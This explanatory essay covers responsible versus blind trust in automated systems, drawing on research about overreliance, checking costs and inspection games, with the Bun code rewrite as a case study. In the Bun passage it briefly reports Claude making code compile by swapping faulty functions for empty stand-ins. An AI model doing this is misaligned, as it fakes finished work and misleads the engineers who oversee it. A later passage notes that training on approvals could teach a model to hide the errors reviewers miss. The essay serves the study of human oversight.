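# Responsible and blind trust in automated systems: how people check work they cannot fully verify

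## What do responsible trust and blind trust mean?

Research on trust in automation studies how people decide when to depend on a machine's work. It began with pilots, plant operators and ships' crews, and now includes programmers, doctors and lawyers who use AI models. It focuses on the overseer, a person responsible for the output of a system or of other people, who can accept that output, check it or reject it. Overseers seldom have time to check everything.

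In May 2026, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, had to decide whether to accept more than a million lines of new code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (jarred, 2026) describes how he translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust using Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The job took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once and writing some 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. A person reading one line per second would need about 278 hours, or seven working weeks, to read a million lines.

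He did not read all the code, but he read the translation guide the model had to follow, watched the output as it came, and compared much of the new code side by side with the old. Other copies of Claude reviewed every line, and he checked that they were catching real discrepancies. Bun's existing tests make over a million comparisons on each operating system. He waited until all of them passed and made sure the test system was not skipping any. When the model got code to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, he changed the instructions, and it stopped. He then merged the code into Bun's main version, although he was not yet confident enough to release it to users. The rewrite had 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and now did not), and the team has since fixed them all.

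### Trust, reliance and checking

Whether this engineer trusted Claude depends on what "trust" means. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that writers on legal and medical AI still cite, defines trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an output, whatever you think of its source.

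Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See object that such definitions don't separate trust from other influences on behaviour, such as workload or operators' confidence in their own skill. They prefer a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this sequence, so someone can trust a system without using it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but still work by hand because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

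People can also rely on a system without trusting it. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) points out that for many people who go to court without a lawyer, a language model is the only help available. Such a person may distrust the model and still file what it wrote.

Trust also does not rule out checking, which is the effort a person spends finding out whether an output is right. A lawyer who fully expects a citation to be genuine may still look it up, because under New York's model rule a signature certifies that the review took place, and a false certificate can bring sanctions. Philosophers disagree about whether it still counts as trust if the person keeps checking. People can also check work after they have started relying on it, as the Bun team did when it kept running security reviews and automated bug searches once the new code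 was in the main version.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system, namely how reliable it is for a given task. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and the system's real capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. In Lee and See's example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

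A single level of trust in a whole system is too coarse, however, because a system can be good at one job and bad at another. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for the degree to which trust follows the capabilities of particular functions and modes, not just those of the whole system. They use "temporal specificity" for the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. New York's court administration distinguishes between functions in its policy for staff, which Williams reports deems general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing but treats translation and transcription as less sensitive. In the Bun rewrite, most regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A reviewer who knew this could trust the translation in general and read those passages with suspicion.

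Even a careful lawyer can be poorly calibrated without evidence of how a tool fails. Williams finds that New York's rules tell lawyers to understand each tool's limitations, but that nobody has assembled the evidence on how often legal AI tools fail, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice.

### Misuse, disuse and two ways of failing to look

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley set out the standard vocabulary for describing how reliance on automation goes wrong: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. If it is rare enough, most alerts from even a sensitive alarm will be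 false, and people learn to ignore them. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people left in charge.

Researchers trace misuse to two overlapping habits, automation complacency and automation bias. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring a person's tendency toward complacency, finds that most definitions of complacency share the same elements: a person monitors an automated system, looks at it less often than some norm requires, and performance suffers as a result. The norm matters because someone who samples a system's output at a sensible rate will still miss an occasional failure, so a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. Yet the same paper notes that experimenters have often measured complacency as a failure to detect an error or a slow response to one.

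*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the usual definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead to an omission error, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a lawyer overlooks a binding precedent that the model did not mention. It can also lead to a commission error, where a person follows wrong advice, as when a lawyer cites a case that the model invented.

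Researchers draw the line between automation bias and complacency differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, so they would class as complacency most of the omission errors that Mosier and colleagues classed as automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on both, concludes that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. It also reports both in experts and novices. In practice, an overseer needs to question the advice they receive and also check for problems when they receive none.

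Language models may pose a particular problem because their recommendations are fluent and coherent. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that people who receive such a recommendation put less mental effort into coming up with an alternative and are more likely to accept it uncritically.

### What "responsible" and "blind" add

The nearest research term to "responsible trust" is appropriate reliance, which means relying on correct outputs and not on wrong ones. The nearest to "blind trust" is overreliance, which means accepting wrong outputs. The opposite mistake, rejecting correct outputs, is called underreliance. Neither "responsible trust" nor "blind trust" is a standard technical term.

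Whether trust is responsible or blind depends on how a person comes to rely on a system, not on the result. A person who trusts responsibly adjusts how much they check the system's work according to the evidence of error and how serious an error would be. A person who trusts blindly hands the decision over to the system, and new evidence of error no longer changes how much they rely on it.

The two kinds of judgement can differ. Suppose a system makes no mistakes for a month, and its overseer approves everything unread. Her reliance was appropriate for every output, but it was blind if no warning would have made her look. The Bun engineer's record is worse, since at least 19 faults got into the main version. But he changed the process when he saw it going wrong, and he held back the release while he was not fully confident. If his account, which is the only one, is accurate, his trust was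 much closer to responsible.

### Two rates, and why approvals do not show them

Williams explains that appropriate reliance on a given tool and task depends on both how often the overseer accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Someone who accepts everything scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second, and someone who rejects everything does the reverse.

Two overseers each reject 10 outputs from the same batch of 100, in which 10 are wrong. The first checks carefully and rejects exactly the 10 wrong outputs. The second rejects 10 at random without looking at any, which on average means rejecting one wrong output and nine good ones.

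| Overseer | Outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the 10 wrong ones | 90 of 100 | 90 of 90 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 |
| Rejects 10 at random (average) | 90 of 100 | 81 of 90 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 |
| Accepts everything | 100 of 100 | 90 of 90 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 10 |

The first two overseers accept the same share of outputs, so a manager who sees only the record of approvals cannot tell them apart. Random rejection does not improve the accepted work. On average, 9 of the 90 accepted outputs are wrong, the same 10% error rate as before. In about a third of batches, the random overseer catches no errors.

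One test of whether an overseer's decisions carry information is to add the share of wrong outputs she rejects to the share of right outputs she accepts. If she rejects a share *r* of all outputs without looking, these rates are on average *r* and 1 − *r*, so they add up to 100% whatever *r* is. The random overseer accepts 90% of the right outputs and rejects 10% of the wrong ones, while an overseer who accepts everything scores 100% and 0%. Only a sum reliably above 100% shows that someone is telling right from wrong. Computing it requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which an experimenter who planted the errors knows but a company with a log of approvals usually does not.

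That example is artificial, but the same problem occurs at work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. Between the start and end of the study, the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging) that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that any human reviewed fell much more, from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without a comment stayed near 50%.

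A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so comments are also only a rough sign of checking. He and colleagues also found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure misses many defects. The large decline in human review barely showed in the company's merge figures.

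Even a person who checks can miss an error. Williams notes that a reader can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing on the page points to a controlling case that the model left out. To find that omission, the lawyer has to redo the research.

### Why responsible trust does not mean checking everything

Responsible trust can involve less than a full check of every output, since checking everything would often take as much effort as the system saves. Professional rules allow for this. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of 2024, which Williams analyses, makes the right amount of verification depend on the tool and the task, and lets a lawyer check less when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. The right amount also depends on how the effort of checking compares with the harm an error would cause.

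In practice, how much people check also depends on factors beyond that calculation, such as the system's record. A long run of good results is a fair reason to check less, but according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency also becomes more likely during such a run.

The number of outputs or systems that one person oversees also matters. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations and found that human review was less common for pull requests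 with traces of AI authorship, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for much of it.

Finally, an overseer may or may not be able to judge the work. The Bun engineer made this easier by having the model copy the old program's structure closely, so that anyone who understood the Zig code could follow the Rust. Overseers of AI research agents, systems that run experiments and write up the results, often have less information. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 such systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

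## Is trust that keeps checking still trust?

In one sense of the word, the engineer who rewrote Bun did not fully trust Claude, because he kept checking its work. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust in which a person stops asking whether something will do its job. A novice climber who tests her rope and keeps telling herself it will hold relies on the rope but does not yet trust it. An experienced climber trusts it because she has stopped thinking about it, which frees her attention for the climb.

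Nguyen breaks this attitude into two dispositions: to accept straight away that the rope will hold, and to turn aside doubts about that acceptance. A reason can still overcome these dispositions, but it has to be stronger than the reasons that would ordinarily count against the belief. Someone who distrusts a thing actively questions it. Nguyen also describes a neutral state between trust and distrust, an idea he takes from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which a person doesn't resist doubts when they come up. Nguyen noticed what trust adds to reliance after another driver hit his car head-on. He thought no worse of other drivers and depended on them just as much, but he could no longer put the danger out of his mind.

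Keren, in *Trust and Belief*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what reasons trust gives people. If Sandy asks you to take her word for something and you believe her without weighing your other evidence, she can't complain that you should have weighed it. Evelyn, who only meant to give you a good piece of evidence, could fairly make that complaint. Keren concludes that a trusted person's word is both evidence and a "preemptive" reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In trust generally, those are reasons to take precautions. A shop owner who switches on a camera to watch an employee before leaving him alone with the till does not really trust him, even if she believes he is honest.

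Keren also contrasts two pairs of doctors. Reina and Rebecca each examine a patient, reach a tentative diagnosis and then compare notes, so if they agree, each has gained some evidence. Tim and Tom each believe a diagnosis only because the other believes it. They have no evidence for it, and neither can go on believing it on that basis once he learns that the other is relying on him. Two code reviewers who each approved a change because the other had approved it would be in the same position.

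*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that trust, even if it means not checking, is often the only rational course. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he has not gathered the evidence for either, and he suspects he lacks the mathematical ability to follow the evidence for relativity. One person cannot collect all the relevant evidence, and someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

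Hardwig argues that a layperson who defers to an expert needs good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. You could ask several doctors about a cardiologist, for example, although you would then be relying on those doctors. If you have no way of finding out who the experts are, you cannot rationally defer to them. Hardwig's argument therefore supports accepting a claim without checking it, provided you have grounds for relying on its source. He adds that he can choose where to keep his intellectual independence, but an overseer cannot use this to decide which outputs to check.

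### Trust that follows the evidence

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should base trust on evidence of trustworthiness, and that more trust is not good in itself. Nguyen cites her observation that you can trust a doctor for their professionalism without expecting goodwill. Lee and See similarly argue that people's trust in a machine should rise and fall with its reliability. On both views, checking helps people decide where to place their trust, so it does not show a lack of trust.

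Nguyen and Keren don't defend groundless trust either. Nguyen's climber may have decided to trust the rope because it has held many times. Nguyen also calls people gullible if they build every new technology into their lives without thinking about it. Keren holds that you cannot trust someone unless you believe they are trustworthy, and that this belief can rest on evidence.

The disagreement is about what happens once trust is in place. Keren discusses a familiar example in which someone hears that a trusted friend has embezzled money meant for the needy, and disbelieves it without weighing the evidence. This may be loyalty in a friend, but an overseer who reacted the same way to a bug report would be trusting blindly.

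Annette Baier thought people could rely on objects but not trust them, so on her view nobody can trust software. She distinguished trust from reliance by how people may react when it fails. If a colleague happens to pass your door before noon every day, and you use this as your signal to leave for class, you may be disappointed when she doesn't appear, but you can't reasonably criticise her. If she promised to knock and didn't, you may feel betrayed. Nguyen replies that people do feel betrayed by a phone or a rope, because they had made it part of how they think and act. Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher, thinks the complaint is really against the designers. In practice, an overseer can hold a colleague answerable for a broken promise, but when software fails she has to turn to its makers or to whoever chose to use it.

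### Trust as work saved

Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, treats trust as a way to save the work of monitoring and verifying, an economic view that sets aside its moral side. His Promise Theory, which he proposed in 2004 to describe software that runs without central control, treats both people and machines as agents that make promises. A promise is a declared intention, and no agent can make one on another's behalf. Anyone who depends on an agent therefore has to judge whether it will keep its promises.

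Burgess divides trust into two parts. The first is an assessment of trustworthiness, based on past dealings and reputation, which people use to decide whether to engage with an agent at all. The second is attentiveness, or how often they then check on the agent. In NLnet's 2024 interview *Mark Burgess*, he explains that he concluded from a study of Wikipedia editing that remaining mistrust drives attentiveness. People avoid those they don't trust at all and don't check on those they trust too much, so checking happens between these extremes.

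He connects the two parts with a formula modelled on kinetic energy:

v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk) / ρ)

Here *v* is the checking rate and *V_S* is the receiver's estimate of how well the sender will deliver. The receiver compares that estimate with *V_R*, its assessment of its own effort in accepting the promise. "Risk" is the part of the gap between *V_R* and *V_S* that the receiver accepts, and *ρ* is how heavy the involvement is. Suppose the gap is 9 units and *ρ* is 2. A receiver who accepts no risk checks at a rate of 3, while one who accepts 5 units of risk checks at a rate of 2. In Burgess's scheme the work of checking is ½*ρv*², so it falls from 9 units to 4, and the 5 units of work saved equal the risk accepted. If the sender's estimated level is higher than the receiver's own, the receiver doesn't need to check.

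The units are arbitrary, and the square comes from the analogy with energy, so the formula can't be used to work out how often to check. It also leaves out the chance that a check will miss an error. But it shows how someone can trust a supplier enough to use it and still keep checking it. Burgess calls the checking part "kinetic trust" in one passage and "kinetic mistrust" in another. He agrees with Nguyen and Keren that a person who trusts completely does not check, but he treats complete trust as one end of a scale.

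If a machine does the checking, you have to trust that machine, as Burgess points out in the interview. He thinks the people who sell "zero trust" security are really asking customers to trust them. Hardwig's patient has the same problem when he asks other doctors about the cardiologist, because he then has to trust those doctors. The Bun engineer faced it too, which is why he checked the work of the copies of Claude that did the reviewing. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, argues that we need a basic trust in our senses and surroundings before we can form any justified beliefs, which would mean that every check relies on something nobody has checked.

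Full checking takes more work when the chain of suppliers is long. Burgess argues that when trust is minimal, every party has to deal directly with every other. A source, a client and three intermediaries form 10 pairs, and with ten intermediaries there are 66. He notes that people often choose to trust because they cannot keep track of so many relationships.

### Users who have no alternative

Burgess's Downstream Principle holds that whoever receives a promise has the final power over the outcome. The receiver can reject what arrives, plan for failure or arrange a second supplier. If the promise fails, Burgess writes, the receiver "only has its own policy to blame". He says the same of someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot, because that person took on the risk by choosing to use the chatbot.

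This is reasonable for a company that can choose among several suppliers, but much less convincing for someone who goes to court in New York without a lawyer and has only a language model to turn to. Burgess defines causal responsibility as the freedom to get the service elsewhere. The litigant has no such freedom, so by his definition she is not causally responsible for relying on the model. Yet he also says users are always responsible for their use of a service, because nobody forced them to use it. He tries to reconcile the two by saying that an agent without alternatives has "promised away its own independence". That may describe a firm that let itself become dependent on one supplier, but the litigant never had independence to give up.

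The principle still correctly identifies who bears the loss. If the model invents a case, the litigant's claim suffers whether or not she had a choice. Burgess leaves the question of whether she deserves blame to social norms and the law. In his theory, an agent's main protection against a bad supplier is to walk away. People who cannot do that depend more on courts and regulators to put duties on the supplier.

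### Questioning an output and questioning a source

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate questioning whether to rely on a source from questioning each thing it produces. Nguyen imagines Esi, who studies how human memory fails and accepts that her own can fail too. He argues that she still trusts her memory as long as she doesn't question what she remembers about breakfast or her next doctor's appointment. Similarly, an overseer can accept a system's outputs without question and still review every month whether to keep using it.

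But these two kinds of questioning overlap, because much of the evidence about a source comes from its outputs. To review the system, the overseer has to examine some of its outputs, and while she does, she is not trusting them in Nguyen's sense. Keren treats trust as a matter of degree, so a shop owner who counts the till once a month presumably trusts her employee more than an owner who films hers all day.

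The overseer also has to decide how much evidence should make her reconsider the system. Suppose she checks 20 randomly chosen outputs a month, recognises every error she sees, and reconsiders only if she finds three or more. If 1% of outputs are wrong, she will reconsider in about one month in a thousand. If the error rate rises to 20%, she will reconsider in about 79% of months.

Her rule lets her ignore a stray mistake, much as Nguyen says he could catch a friend in one error about film trivia and still trust him on the subject. But it also makes her respond when the system gets much worse. Her trust would be blind if no realistic number of errors could make her reconsider. How many errors should make her reconsider depends on how much harm an error would do, and three wrong drug doses in 20 would be far too many.

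### When delegation can be withdrawn

Reviewing a source does little good if the overseer cannot act on what she finds. Nguyen warns that people build tools such as Google Search so deeply into their thinking that giving them up would be hard. The company behind such a tool can also change how it works without users noticing, and other developers keep changing the components the tool relies on. A person may therefore have had good reasons to trust a tool at first and now be relying on something quite different.

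An overseer who wants to withdraw a delegation needs a way to learn that the system is failing and something to fall back on, such as a second supplier or people who can still do the work. She also has to act before the harm is done. The Bun engineer held back the release and so could still abandon the new code before users depended on it.

The litigant who has only a language model lacks that option. She would stop relying on it if she could, and a court or a charity could make that possible by finding her a lawyer. Her reliance looks like blind trust from the outside because evidence of error doesn't change it.

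## When is a check worth its cost?

A simpler calculation than Burgess's accounts for the chance that a check misses an error. It uses the probability *p* that an output is wrong, the detection rate *d* (the probability that checking a wrong output reveals the error), the loss *L* from an undetected error, and the cost *c* of one check.

If the overseer accepts an output unchecked, her expected loss is *p* × *L*. If she checks it, she pays *c* whatever happens, and an error still gets through when the output is wrong and the check misses it. Her expected loss is then *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

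p × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that one check prevents on average. Dividing both sides by *d* × *L* shows that checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose a missed error costs $500, a check takes $5 of the overseer's time, and she catches 80% of the errors in the work she checks. A check is then worth its cost when the error rate is above 5 / (0.8 × 500), or 1.25%. It prevents $8 of loss on average at an error rate of 2%, but only $4 at 1%.

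| Error rate | Expected loss per output, unchecked | Expected loss plus cost, checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 1.25% | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| 2% | $10.00 | $7.00 |
| 5% | $25.00 | $10.00 |

Fixing the errors a check finds also costs money. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who can do a task themselves or hand it to an AI, includes the cost of redoing the task. If that cost is $100, each caught error saves only $400, and the error rate above which the check is worth its cost rises to about 1.6%. The model also lets the worker choose how thoroughly to check, with each extra bit of effort revealing less than the one before. In the example, a second $5 of reading might raise the detection rate from 80% to 90%. Even without counting the cost of redoing the task, that prevents only another $1 of loss at an error rate of 2%, and the extra reading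 would be worth its cost only if more than 10% of outputs were wrong.

Whether a check is worth its cost also depends on who bears the loss. A reviewer who spends the full $5 of effort but would suffer only $100 of the $500 loss has a personal threshold of 6.25%. Judged by her own costs and losses, she isn't careless if she skips some checks that her employer would want her to make.

When all outputs look alike to the overseer, the rule gives the same result for each, so she should check everything or nothing. Deming's criterion for factory inspection also has this all-or-nothing form. Overseers who can tell which outputs are more likely to be wrong can do better by checking those. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people made decisions with help from a language model. When they saw one of the displays of the model's uncertainty, they reported searching the internet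 on 51% of the questions the model got wrong and 40% of those it got right. Without any such display, the two rates did not differ significantly.

An output can be unsafe to use even when checking it isn't worth the cost. If the overseer could catch only 10% of errors, then at a 2% error rate a check would prevent only $1 of expected loss, and she should skip it. Each output would still carry an expected loss of $10, and if the output is worth less than that to her, she shouldn't use the system. A lawyer faces this problem when a quick read can't reveal that a model left out a precedent.

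### What a clean record can show

The rule requires a value for *p*, which an overseer learns mainly by checking. Once she stops, she won't find out that the system has got worse unless the errors come to light some other way, such as through complaints. Deming's criterion avoids this problem by assuming that control charts monitor the process all the time.

Suppose someone has checked *n* outputs and found no errors. If a share *q* of outputs contain an error they would detect, the probability of *n* clean checks is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so they can be 95% confident that the rate of detectable errors is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has done 60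 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a complication rate of 5%.

In the worked example, the overseer catches 80% of errors, so an error rate of 1.25% means a detectable error rate of 1%. Setting 3/*n* equal to 1% gives about 300 clean checks. More generally, the detectable error rate at the threshold is *c*/*L*, so she needs about 3*L*/*c* clean checks whatever her detection rate. To be this sure that she can stop, she has to spend 3*L*, the cost of three missed errors, which here is $1,500.

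Many systems that are good enough to leave unchecked would fail this test. A system with a 1% error rate has only a 9% chance of getting through 300 checks without a detected error, compared with 79% for a system with a 0.1% error rate.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using a 95% upper bound to be conservative can lead to poor decisions, because the bound is pessimistic and the checking rule should use an average. If the overseer starts out treating every detectable error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, her average estimate falls below 1% after 99 clean checks. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" starting assumption, it takes 50. Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what one already knows, such as how often similar systems fail. So someone who wants to be nearly certain needs 300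 clean checks, but someone who only wants to minimise her expected loss may be able to stop earlier.

All these figures depend on errors being independent, the sample being random and the system being stable. If one misunderstood instruction spoils 50 outputs in a row, the overseer learns little more from 300 consecutive checks than she would from six independent ones. If she picks the outputs that are quickest to read and finds no errors, she has evidence only about outputs of that kind. In the Bun rewrite, a reviewer could have read hundreds of ordinary passages without seeing the lookalike code that caused most of the regressions.

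After a model update, an overseer's record of past checks is no longer a sample from the system she is using, though it may still give her some reason to expect good work. If she handles 20 outputs a day and checks them all, she needs 15 working days to collect 300 checks. If the vendor updates the model every month, she can then rely on the result for about six working days before she has to start again.

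She could instead keep checking a random share of outputs. Suppose she checks one in 20 and the error rate jumps to 10%. On average she will find the first error after 250 outputs, about 25 of them wrong. If she checks one in five, she will find it after about 63 outputs, about six of them wrong. The extra checks have little value while the system is working well, but they limit the damage when the error rate rises.

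### When the source reacts to being checked

So far we have assumed that the error rate is the same whether or not anyone checks, but a person may behave differently when someone is likely to look. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to inspect and another decides whether to break a rule.

A contractor can do each job properly or cut a corner, which saves him $20 but brings a $100 penalty if the overseer catches him. Her costs are the same as before, and her checks still catch 80% of cut corners. If she checks a share *y* of jobs, the average penalty for cutting a corner is *y* × 0.8 × $100. He gains by cutting every corner if she checks fewer than 25% of jobs, and loses by cutting any if she checks more. But if he always cuts corners she should check every job, and if he never does she should check none, so whatever fixed choices they make,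 one of them would want to change.

The game is in equilibrium only when both act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. If *g* is the contractor's saving and *F* is his penalty, she checks at the rate *g* / (*d* × *F*), or 25%. He cuts corners at the rate *c* / (*d* × *L*), or 1.25%, the same as the threshold in the basic rule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also analyses inspections that can miss a violation, and finds that violations and inspections persist in equilibrium.

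*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), which uses a version of the game in which a check always catches cut corners, notes that how often each player checks or cuts corners depends only on the other's payoffs. Doubling the contractor's penalty halves the overseer's checking rate but leaves the rate of cut corners at 1.25%. Halving the cost of a check halves the rate of cut corners and leaves her checking rate at 25%. These results require perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise, so the paper uses an evolutionary model instead.

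The outcome changes if the overseer can commit in advance to a checking strategy. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits and an opponent who can count them. If the inspector can commit to the equilibrium strategy, the opponent obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. In the example, a believable promise to check 26% of jobs at random would keep the contractor honest. The overseer would then find nothing, and by the basic rule she ought to stop checking, but if she did, the contractor would start cutting corners again.

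A translation program makes the same errors whether or not anyone checks its work, so checking can't deter them. Checking only helps the overseer find errors and estimate *p*. A long clean record is therefore a good reason to check less. The distinction is less sharp for an AI model trained on reviewers' approvals, because training could remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. That would lower the detection rate without anyone intending it.

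### Do people check more when it pays?

By the early 2020s, several experiments had found that people accepted wrong AI answers about as often with an explanation as without one. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking those explanations had taken about as much effort as doing the task. They ran five studies with 731 online workers, who had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its path. Wrong paths went through a wall, so participants could check the answer by looking for where the path crossed one.

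| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of maze; highlighted path or none | The path reduced overreliance in 50×50 mazes, with no clear effect in 10×10 or 25×25 mazes |
| 2 | 340, half from study 1 | Highlighted path or written directions | Less overreliance with the highlighted path, in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the path made a mistake | No overreliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall (15 people) |
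| 4 | 114 | Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Choice between higher pay and an explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations that were easier to read, and for explanations in harder mazes |

The results mostly fit the checking rule, but the researchers had predicted that the highlighted path would help in medium mazes too, and study 1 did not show this. Checking a highlighted path takes less effort, but the highlighting probably also raises the detection rate, and the experiments can't separate the two effects. The bonus makes an error more expensive. With the AI wrong a fifth of the time, a perfect check was worth 10 cents per maze at the high bonus and 0.2 cents at the low one. At the study's base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts equal the pay for 30 seconds and about half a second of checking, respectively.

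These were low-stakes puzzles, and their explanations always exposed any mistake, which explanations from real systems rarely do. Participants who checked but missed the error also counted as overrelying, as did those who never checked.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, later derived a similar rule for people who can only accept an AI's answer or solve the problem themselves. A rational person accepts when

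P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Here *P_AI* and *P_H* are the chances that the AI and the person are right, *λ* is the effort of solving the problem, *γ* is the reward for a correct answer and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is equivalent to losing 0.6 pence, someone who would be right 80% of the time does just as well by accepting the answer of an AI that is right 70% of the time. So people can overrely without misjudging anything, because the extra accuracy is worth no more to them than the effort.

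In one experiment, 180 people classified distorted images under a time limit with suggestions from an AI. Without a bonus for independent work, participants accepted the AI's suggestion outright on 51% of images. A flat bonus for solving images correctly themselves cut this to 13%, and a bonus offered only where the AI's confidence was low cut it to 20%. But overall accuracy barely changed. It was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Some participants said they chose to "solve" images even when they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the money. On images where people tended to be better than the AI, though, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%.

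Raising the stakes made people follow wrong advice more often in an experiment by Johnson (2025), *Raising the Stakes*. Fifty-two people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in virtual creatures, with help from an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 images. Those who could earn £4.50 rather than £1.50, and who read that the disease was life-threatening, took longer over each diagnosis but were no more accurate. Johnson suggests that the images were hard to judge, so people under pressure deferred to the AI. Under the rule, a larger loss makes a check worth more only if the person can detect errors. However, both groups rated the task as equally important, so the higher stakes may not have felt higher. The bonus also depended on accuracy over the whole session, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues paid for each maze.

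*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) used a computer simulation of people who copy one another's habits. When the AI was poor and the tasks were hard, making verification easier did not reduce the harm from overreliance, but letting people see that others were verifying did. The simulation makes simple assumptions about verification, and nobody has yet fitted it to data on real work.

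### What the rule leaves out

People can check too little even when they have plenty of evidence that checking is worthwhile. In *Click Or Skip*, Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016) gave 48 people 100 choices between accepting a product immediately and checking it first. Accepting it usually earned 2 points, but one time in ten it lost 11. Checking cost 1 point and prevented this loss, which averaged 1.1 points per choice. On the first choice, 71% of participants checked, but across all 100 choices the rate was only 41%.

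After every choice, participants saw what the other option would have paid, so a lack of information doesn't explain this. Roth and colleagues think people rely on a few remembered cases. Someone who recalls five past choices has a 59% chance of remembering no loss, and will then act as if *p* were zero. The stakes were tiny, since always checking earned only a tenth of a point more per choice than never checking. In another of their experiments, raising the chance that a check would pay off increased checking far more than cutting its cost did, although under the rule only the average benefit and the cost should matter.

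Roth and colleagues also list boredom, impatience and overconfidence as reasons why people skip checks. Boredom could count as part of the cost. If the tedium of a check feels as bad as spending another $5, the threshold in the worked example doubles to 2.5%. But tedium probably grows during the day, and the cost of a check also includes whatever else the overseer could have checked in that time. Habit is harder to include because the rule assumes that she decides afresh about each output, and someone who has approved 200 in a row may no longer be deciding.

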